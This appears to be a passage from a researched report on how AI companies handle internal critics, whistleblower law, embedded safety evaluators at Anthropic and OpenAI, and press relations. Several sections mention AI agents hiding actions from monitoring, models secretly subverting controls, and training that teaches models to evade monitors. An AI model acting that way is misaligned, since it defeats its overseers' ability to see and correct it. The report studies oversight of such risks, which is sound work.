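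His case resembles those of 2026, in that an internal critic shared something with outside experts and disagreed with OpenAI about whether it was confidential. But he says OpenAI told him explicitly what he had done, which later made the company look worse. That experience may be part of why OpenAI said so little in 2026. Much less is known about Izmailov's dismissal, and the two cases do not establish a pattern, because any company with valuable secrets will sometimes dismiss people for leaking them.

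The exit agreements are clearer evidence because the penalty was in writing. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. A former employee could therefore lose money for a criticism that was true and revealed no secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he gave up his equity so he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

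When the terms became public in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. OpenAI then said it would release past employees from the agreements. The terms probably discouraged employees from speaking even without being enforced, because employees could not have known that OpenAI would never enforce them. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited OpenAI for the change. He added that staff "may still fear other forms of retaliation", such as dismissal and lawsuits, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

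In June 2024, Hilton and other current and former AI company staff published an open letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, asking companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, US senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether it did the same itself.

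### Whom the law lets employees tell

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers who report dangers if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This group would probably include Korbak and Balesni. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague authorized to investigate or correct the problem. A company may not punish them for such a report or use a contract to prevent it.

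The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law limits that term to risks on the scale of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A worry that a new design would make models harder to monitor might not qualify. If it did, Balesni's discussions inside OpenAI could be protected. He would have to show that the discussions contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

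SB 53 does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected disclosures. An employee who knew that the company's monitoring had failed could be protected when telling the attorney general, but not when telling METR. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has refused to describe loss-of-control incidents in detail. An employee could give the state some of that detail with legal protection, but an evaluator may be better able to understand it.

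The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including the AI Act, through their employer's internal channel or to a public authority. It also protects people who go public in narrower circumstances, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The directive does not treat a private evaluator as an authority. But it lets a company hire an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel, so a report to an evaluator could be protected if the company had appointed the evaluator to run that channel.

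Neither law therefore gives employees a general right to confide in an evaluator. Employees who do so without the company's agreement risk their jobs, and those who have its agreement still need to know which topics and channels it covers.

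## Contracts for evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An employee who confides in an outside evaluator depends on the evaluator's agreement with the company. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced agreements with evaluators who would work inside the companies for weeks or months. Anthropic gave METR access close to an employee's and the right to publish without approval. OpenAI's evaluators have narrower assignments. One of them, Apollo Research, may publish what an employee says only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

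### Promises in September, bargaining in October

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

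Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter that month, calling for control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want such deep access. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company is still using only in-house. These risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent,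 which nobody can check by querying a finished model.

In private, the companies asked for more control than these promises suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. The companies also feared that evaluators would take what they learned to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

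Reuters did not name its sources, but the companies' replies support part of the account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts. This still gives OpenAI considerable control over the reports, because it can remove any passage it considers confidential.

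One of the sources said that Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR a week later.

### METR's six staff at Anthropic

Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported on 15 October. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions.

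Anthropic does not let evaluators see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. An earlier news report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead described these as subjects that Anthropic could redact from METR's publications. Redaction would restrict evaluators less, because they could still take into account material they had read but could not quote. Without access, they may not know that anything is missing.

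The exclusion of architecture is the most likely to affect METR's work, because some designs make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic fears leaks because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it, which leaves Anthropic to judge how much METR needs them.

METR has more freedom over what it publishes. Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. Only months earlier, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its reviews of the company's risk reports.

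Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers:

- Tier one: the evaluator carries out a narrow investigation with whatever access Anthropic grants, and needs approval to publish.
- Tier two: the evaluator receives more information and publishes without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public.
- Tier three: the evaluator has similar publication rights, plus access like an employee's.

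Only METR is in tier three. SecureBio is in tier one and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. It starts newer partners with fewer rights so it can check whether they have the necessary skills and can keep a secret.

That is sensible, but it means that an evaluator hoping for promotion writes its first reports when it has most to gain from pleasing Anthropic. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether Anthropic promoted an evaluator because it was discreet or because its reports were mild. METR's history is somewhat reassuring. In May it publicly disputed Anthropic's claim about its staff survey, and five months later it got the best access of any evaluator.

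Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot choose them or send them away.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic. They point to Anthropic's ties to the AI safety movement, from which METR emerged. METR replies that it takes no funding from the big AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models. Shared beliefs are harder to rule out as a source of bias than payments. They could make METR too trusting of Anthropic's staff, but they could equally make it more alarmed about AI than the company would like. METR's willingness to dispute Anthropic's claims is better evidence of its independence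 than its social ties are. To limit one conflict of interest, Anthropic has kept the embedded team's work from METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects.

### Accenture as partner and evaluator

In September, Anthropic announced that it had chosen Faculty, an AI business that the consulting firm Accenture bought in 2026, as its first embedded evaluator. Under the plan, Faculty will simulate attacks on Anthropic's models, test their safeguards, and check whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic said at the time that it was still working out what Faculty would see and how Faculty would report.

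Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Clubic points out, however, that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase. The two partners also plan to invest at least $1 billion each in this field over five years, so Accenture has much more than a single fee at stake in staying on good terms with Anthropic.

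Some invented numbers show how this could matter. Imagine that Accenture has spent $400 million of its billion, and that half of that would be wasted if the partnership collapsed. If a harsh report raised the chance of a collapse by only 2 percentage points, its expected cost to Accenture would be

0.02 × $200 million = $4 million.

This could easily exceed the profit on the evaluation itself.

Accenture also has reasons to be strict. It sells advice to many other clients, who would trust it less if someone showed that it had whitewashed an evaluation. It could also survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small research group could. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

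Readers will find it hard to judge which motive is stronger, especially if Anthropic also controls the text. Anthropic said in October that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture, which has the most obvious financial tie to Anthropic, therefore has less freedom to publish than METR, which takes no fee. Accenture could reduce the doubt by disclosing how much it earns from Anthropic and separating its evaluators from the staff who manage the partnership.

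Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work. Researchers have tested a version of that idea with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

### OpenAI's starting point

OpenAI had already tried embedded evaluation that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, a period that partly overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The two could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted on site, and they used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building.

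The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed every flaw that affected safeguards in use, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. The public got only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

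Secrecy was easy to justify here because a full description of the flaws might have helped someone exploit them. But readers could not tell whether OpenAI had cut only the dangerous details. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future, and OpenAI's November agreements provide some.

### The four agreements of November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the evaluators. ITPro quotes the company's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each evaluator's access depends on its assignment.

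Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that tough tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. To examine them, Apollo can query unfinished versions of models and study training data, reward records and the models' reasoning.

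Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab can see a handful of models with their raw chain of thought, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. It can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected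 its conclusions.

Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only in-house, but a severe restriction bars it from publishing results about such models. If it found that the in-house model deceived its testers and the released ones did not, its public report could include only the results for the released models. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee would receive the complete findings, which is a safeguard if the committee acts on them, but customers and regulators would still not know about the deception.

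METR has the broadest question of the four. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that METR would set its own priorities within the chosen run and the agreed access. METR can study transcripts, monitoring records and versions of the model from different points in the run. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

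Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will use its own software to monitor training runs and find faults. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work is closer to technical help than to an audit, though it may well make OpenAI's models safer.

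OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and "responsible disclosure periods". A cooling-off period usually stops people from moving straight to a job where they could use what they have just learned. Few people are qualified for this work, and a long cooling-off period would leave even fewer available. A disclosure period usually gives a company time to fix a weakness before attackers can read about it. A long one could make a report useless by the time it is published. METR expected some findings in its four-company study to be out of date within months.

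Under its terms, Transluce first takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It may also approach the committee directly. All of these people are within OpenAI's own structure, though Transluce describes the committee as independent. Transluce can tell readers about refused requests whatever the committee decides.

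The table compares the agreements at both companies. A dash marks a point that the statements described so far leave open.

| Evaluator | Who chose it, and who pays | What it sees | Whom it may interview | Who can cut text | Can it disclose cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it; METR takes no fee | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff see, except customer data, privileged information and architecture | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Yes, and it can contest them |
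| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it; – | Material for one chapter of a risk report | – | Anthropic, which must approve publication | – |
| Accenture and Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic chose them and pays for the first phase | Less than METR | – | – | – |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it; – | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | OpenAI, for confidential information | Yes |
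| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it; – | The internals of models in training | – | OpenAI, for confidential information | – |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it; METR takes no fee | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | – | OpenAI, for confidential information | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it; no fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI, for non-public information; no results on in-house models | Yes, if they affect its conclusions |

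### An engineer tells Apollo about a gap in monitoring

Apollo has described more detailed rules on staff conversations than any of the other evaluators. In a hypothetical case that illustrates them, an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that the monitor for suspicious reasoning was switched off for a week while thousands of agents were working.

OpenAI must have approved the engineer for such conversations. If it has not, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with her. Some employees would end the conversation at that point, particularly after the dismissals in October. The week must also fall within the period, and involve the models, that Apollo may examine. This example assumes that it does, and that the gap bears on Apollo's fourth claim, that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

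Apollo now knows something important but cannot publish it on the engineer's word. It has two ways forward.

Apollo can look for independent proof. If the monitoring records show no alerts for that week and the transcripts show agents working throughout, Apollo can establish the gap without mentioning the conversation. OpenAI may then ask it to remove confidential details, such as how the monitor works, but not to cut a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its conclusion and explain how any redactions affect it.

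If Apollo cannot get the records, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming what the engineer said. If OpenAI provides one, Apollo can publish the information. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo might write, for example, that it could not determine whether monitoring was continuous, because OpenAI had declined to attest to information from staff. Readers would still not learn that the monitor had been off for a week.

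There are fair reasons for the rule. An engineer can be wrong about a system that another team runs, or may have heard of the gap second-hand. A formal statement also commits the company in a way that an informal conversation does not. When METR pressed Anthropic about a written answer in 2025, Anthropic rechecked it and found it might be wrong.

The rule also gives OpenAI a say over a finding that may embarrass it, and may expose the engineer. OpenAI would learn from a request for an attestation that somebody has talked about the monitor. If only five of the approved employees knew about the gap, OpenAI could quickly work out who. Apollo can protect her better by finding the proof itself, so its access to records is more valuable than the list of things it may look at suggests.

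A refusal still tells readers something. Imagine that evaluators ask for 20 attestations and that five of the statements are damaging. OpenAI declines four of the five, and its cautious lawyers also decline three of the 15 harmless ones. Of the seven refusals, four conceal something damaging:

4 / 7 ≈ 57 per cent, compared with 5 / 20 = 25 per cent of all the statements.

Readers would be right to treat a refusal as a warning, though not as proof. Each refusal would raise some suspicion of OpenAI, so it would have a reason to attest to minor faults. If a fault were serious, it might well refuse and accept the suspicion.

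### Narrow scope and missing standards

Researchers outside the programme immediately complained that OpenAI had promised more. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a report by NPR, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had "very narrow scopes". She said only two seemed able to talk to employees, and that such interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. She also said none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages.

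OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

The published terms support the critics on scope. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

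OpenAI is right that the industry has no agreed standard for embedded evaluators, but it could have built on existing work. The AI Evaluator Forum had already published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for evaluators, which Transluce will use to document its terms. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR a day later. The lack of a standard may explain why OpenAI's four agreements differ so much from one another, but not why OpenAI offered METR less than Anthropic had a month before, or less than Altman had promised.

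A better defence of OpenAI is that a narrow evaluation can still find serious problems. The summer pilot covered only the monitoring system, and two researchers found flaws that OpenAI had missed. METR will now examine the company's largest training run of its kind and choose what to look for within it. Six people with four months can probably learn more about subversion this way than by examining the whole company. But someone has to choose the narrow scope well, and OpenAI has to agree to it.

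Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and objects that OpenAI approves members of the research teams and can choose which staff they speak to. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Transluce's terms describe the vetting of evaluators as a check for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which any company would want before giving outsiders access to its systems. The choice of staff is more worrying, because a company could keep evaluators from the people who know most about its failures, even while sharing every document.

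Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI was not forced to do it, but he thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He is in dispute with OpenAI, but the terms do show that the pledge is unfulfilled. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, and it will be clearer then whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI have not yet settled the details.

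### Trade secrets against the evaluators' letter

Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing for possible stock market listings at valuations that could reach a trillion dollars, so a leaked training method could be very expensive. Such a leak is plausible because METR now has people at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, the kind of overlap the companies had discussed banning.

But approving what evaluators write does little to prevent that sort of leak, because an evaluator who wanted to help a rival would tell the rival directly rather than publish a report. Strict security for people and equipment is a better way to reduce the risk. OpenAI used escorts and devices that stayed on site, and Anthropic separates METR's embedded team from their colleagues at METR.

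The companies have a stronger case for restricting publication when it would reveal secrets. Evaluators can often protect those secrets by removing a detail and keeping the conclusion, as METR did in 2025 with Anthropic's estimate of computing power. Such cuts are compatible with the open letter's call for evaluators to control their findings, as long as the evaluator decides what it concludes and can tell readers what is missing.

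The hardest cases are those in which the finding itself is confidential. For example, Apollo might discover that a particular way of rewarding models teaches them to evade their monitors. The reward method would be both valuable intellectual property and the cause of the danger. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to cut even the evidence for its conclusion. Apollo could still publish the conclusion, but other researchers could not check it, and rival companies might go on making the same mistake.

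A person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap between secrets and safety can lead to arguments and redactions. Anthropic's terms with METR handle the problem better than OpenAI's terms with Apollo, because Anthropic and METR defined the categories of redaction in advance and METR can publicly dispute how Anthropic applies them. Apollo can explain the effect of a redaction, but OpenAI's power to redact covers confidential information in general.

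A voluntary contract is least able to meet the letter's third demand, protection from retaliation, because a company can keep every promise in the contract and then decline to sign another. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Transluce will be writing its first report while the terms of its return are still unsettled. The more than 200 signatures on the letter show that many researchers want protection, but they give evaluators no way to enforce it.

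### What the accord and the laws add

President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. It is voluntary, although Trump calls it "morally binding". One of its four measures commits the companies to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but the one-page text does not specify how those evaluators should carry out their reviews. A company could therefore cite almost any of the agreements described here as compliance. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, says its assessments support its commitments under the accord. It was referring to a group that includes Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

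The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is more specific about time, with a guideline of 20 business days. Transluce's six weeks come to about 30 working days before subtracting holidays, and Apollo's four months to more than 80, so both easily meet it. But Transluce could use all 30 days and still be unable to publish its results on an in-house model.

Illinois has gone beyond voluntary commitments with SB 315, a law that MINT cites on access for auditors. A legal duty to admit auditors would stop a company from refusing all further audits after a harsh report, but it would help an individual auditor less if the company could hire a different one next time.

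California's SB 53 might protect the engineer in the Apollo example if she reported the gap in monitoring to the attorney general, but not if she told Apollo.

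## AI companies' dealings with reporters and critical non-profits

Evaluators such as METR can now point to a written agreement if an AI company restricts their work. Reporters usually rely on interviews, advance copies and invitations, which a company can stop offering at any time without giving a reason. Critical non-profits need less from the companies, but in 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand some of their records.

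### Karen Hao and OpenAI

In 2019 OpenAI let Karen Hao, then a reporter at MIT Technology Review, spend three days at its office for the first major profile of the company. She also did nearly three dozen interviews, some with current and former employees. Many of these insiders insisted on anonymity because they did not have permission to talk or feared retaliation.

The profile appeared in February 2020. Hao found a gap between what OpenAI said in public and how it worked "behind closed doors", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). She wrote that competition and the need for money had worn away the company's founding ideals of openness and collaboration.

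OpenAI refused to speak to the journalist Karen Hao for three years, according to a review of her book *Empire of AI* in The Nation (2025). Hao writes in the book that the company's communications team later invited her to interview employees at its headquarters, then withdrew the invitation.

OpenAI's side comes mostly from Sam Altman. Hao quotes an email in which he told staff that the profile was clearly bad for the company, but that her point about OpenAI's image and reality having diverged was fair. In 2025 he wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two books about itself or him, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. He said those two authors were trying to get things right, while some people, whom he did not name, were intent on twisting things.

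On the evidence available, OpenAI's three-year refusal to talk to the reporter looks like punishment for an unwelcome article, although the company has not said that it was. A company has no duty to give interviews, and it may reasonably avoid a reporter it considers unfair. That explanation is weaker here because Altman had privately accepted part of her criticism in an email.

The authors OpenAI helped did not necessarily go easy on it. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, a journalist who investigated Altman for the New Yorker in 2026, credits both Hagey and Hao with strong reporting on why OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023.

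### Embargoes, early access, briefings and exclusives

An embargo is a promise not to publish before an agreed time. For the launch of a new AI model, it typically works like this:

1. The company picks some reporters and offers them information in advance. They must accept the embargo before they see anything.
2. It sends them the announcement, perhaps with test results, and arranges interviews with staff.
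3. The reporters write their articles. They may want comments from independent experts, but the terms can stop them from sharing the material.
4. Everyone publishes at the agreed hour. Reporters who were not invited start work then, when readers are already most interested.
5. A reporter who published early can expect to be left out next time.

Embargoes can make coverage more accurate because they give reporters time to understand a technical document without competing to publish first. They also let the company decide which reporters get that time and what material they receive.

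Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, one of its product leads told Sharon Goldman of Fortune that the company published its safety standards to encourage a "race to the top" among AI labs. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) includes his argument but gives more space to alarming test results and the public reaction to them.

Companies also give selected people early access to their models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, had GPT-5 for two weeks before its launch in August 2025, and disclosed this to his readers. Two weeks is enough to form an opinion of how well a model writes code. But readers of early reviews hear only from people the company chose, and those reviewers know the company will also decide who gets early access to the next model.

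In a background briefing, a company's staff explain something on the condition that the reporter does not name them. When staff speak off the record, the reporter usually agrees not to publish the information at all. Both can help a reporter avoid mistakes, and staff may be more candid when their names will not appear. A company can also use background briefings to criticise an opponent without defending the criticism publicly. Examples are hard to document because readers see only a phrase such as "a person familiar with the matter", which could equally describe a whistleblower.

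In July 2026 OpenAI executives told Axios, in an exclusive, that the company was renewing its support for the American Journalism Project, which funds local news, with $5 million in cash and $3 million in technology credits. OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content said the partnerships showed that "the technology can benefit society" (Axios, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). The choice of outlet is awkward because OpenAI had agreed 18 months earlier to pay for four of Axios's local newsrooms.

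Information from developers can mislead even when reporters copy it accurately. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) showed how developers selected flattering comparisons. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4 from a year earlier, using OpenAI's published scores. A newer version of GPT-4 beat Claude on more than half of the tests for which both had results. OpenAI reported a score of 88.7 per cent for GPT-4o on a general knowledge test after letting it reason step by step, which its rivals had not been allowed to do. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 87.2 per cent.

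Chan's most serious example concerned biological weapons. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five parts of the task of making one. It treated the parts as five separate tests and applied a standard correction, which lowers the usual 5 per cent threshold for a chance result to

5% / 5 = 1%.

By that stricter standard, OpenAI found no statistically significant effect. Chan argued that OpenAI should have added the results together because the five parts belonged to one task, and that doing so gave a significant effect for people with some expertise. Researchers commonly use the correction when they test several separate questions, so this may have been an honest disagreement over method. Either way, a reporter with a few hours before an embargo ended would have struggled to notice the choice of method. Chan also warned that exaggerated claims can be unintentional, because even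 developers find it hard to compare models.

### OpenAI's payments to news organisations

By January 2025 OpenAI had ties to 19 news publishers and organisations, including the Associated Press, The Atlantic and Le Monde, according to Nieman Lab (2025). Many of these are licensing deals, in which an AI company pays to use a publisher's articles. In its agreement with Axios, OpenAI funded newsrooms directly for the first time, paying for new ones in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, had earlier criticised the "welfare-state mentality" of media companies that begged OpenAI and Google for money.

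OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed in 2024 to support AI projects at five city news organisations, including The Philadelphia Inquirer and The Seattle Times. Each was to get $500,000 to hire a specialist for two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). OpenAI says its local news partnerships are part of its mission and not commercially necessary. Local newspapers are short of money, and publishers have a good claim to be paid when AI companies use their work.

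Several of these outlets still report bad news about OpenAI. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal revealed that 42 state attorneys general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, notes that the newspaper's parent company licenses content to OpenAI. The Journal was also the first to report the dismissals of the three safety researchers. A month after the subpoena, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report that 17 news organisations had accused OpenAI of withholding evidence in their copyright cases.

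These examples show that money from OpenAI does not prevent critical coverage, but they do not rule out a smaller effect, such as a gentler headline or a story an editor never assigned. No published study appears to have measured whether coverage changes after a publisher signs a deal with an AI company.

A researcher could do so by comparing outlets before and after. Suppose that 40 per cent of AI articles were critical of OpenAI at two groups of outlets. One group signs deals, and its share falls to 34 per cent. The other group signs none, and its share falls to 38 per cent. The estimated effect of the deals is then

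(34 − 40) − (38 − 40) = −4 percentage points.

The second group matters because coverage might have become milder everywhere for another reason, such as a year with few AI scandals. These figures are invented.

Research on advertising gives some reason to expect licensing deals to affect coverage. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) compared US newspapers' coverage of car safety recalls with manufacturers' advertising in those newspapers. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised more regularly over the previous two years, and the difference was larger for more serious recalls. A licensing deal may create less pressure than advertising because the payments are usually fixed for years, though the publisher will still want a renewal.

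Publishers that have no deal can also have a financial conflict of interest. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles without permission, and its own reporters cover the case. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* argues that the law allows such use and describes the company's work training journalists.

### The purchase of TBPN

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a talk show about technology and business that streams live for three hours every weekday. Its guests have included OpenAI's Sam Altman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. The companies did not disclose the price. The local broadcaster KQ2 reported that the Financial Times had estimated it in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars.

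When it acquired the tech talk show TBPN, OpenAI (2026) said that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and that the agreement explicitly protected this independence. The company argued that the show's credibility depended on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts to go easier on OpenAI, and joked that he would help by making "occasional stupid decisions".

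The rest of the arrangement makes this promise harder to rely on. TBPN's staff report to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, and OpenAI wants them to help with its communications and marketing. People who promote a company as part of their job will find it awkward to criticise it on air.

TBPN will also wind down its advertising business, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*. Net Influencer, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the show earned about $5 million from advertising in 2025 and was on course for more than $30 million in 2026. Its sponsors included Google's Gemini, a rival to OpenAI's products. Without advertisers, TBPN won't have to please them, but it will also lose the income that could have kept it going if it fell out with OpenAI.

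Martin Peers of The Information called the promise of independence "irrelevant" because he could not imagine TBPN doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI anyway. If he is right, OpenAI's purchase of the show removed little scrutiny of the company. It may have more effect on what viewers hear about OpenAI's competitors and regulation, where they could mistake the company's interests for the hosts' opinions. Nobody has published a comparison of the show before and after the sale.

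### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees that had worked on California's SB 53. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself, a small watchdog group called The Midas Project, and that group's founder, Tyler Johnston. In all, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

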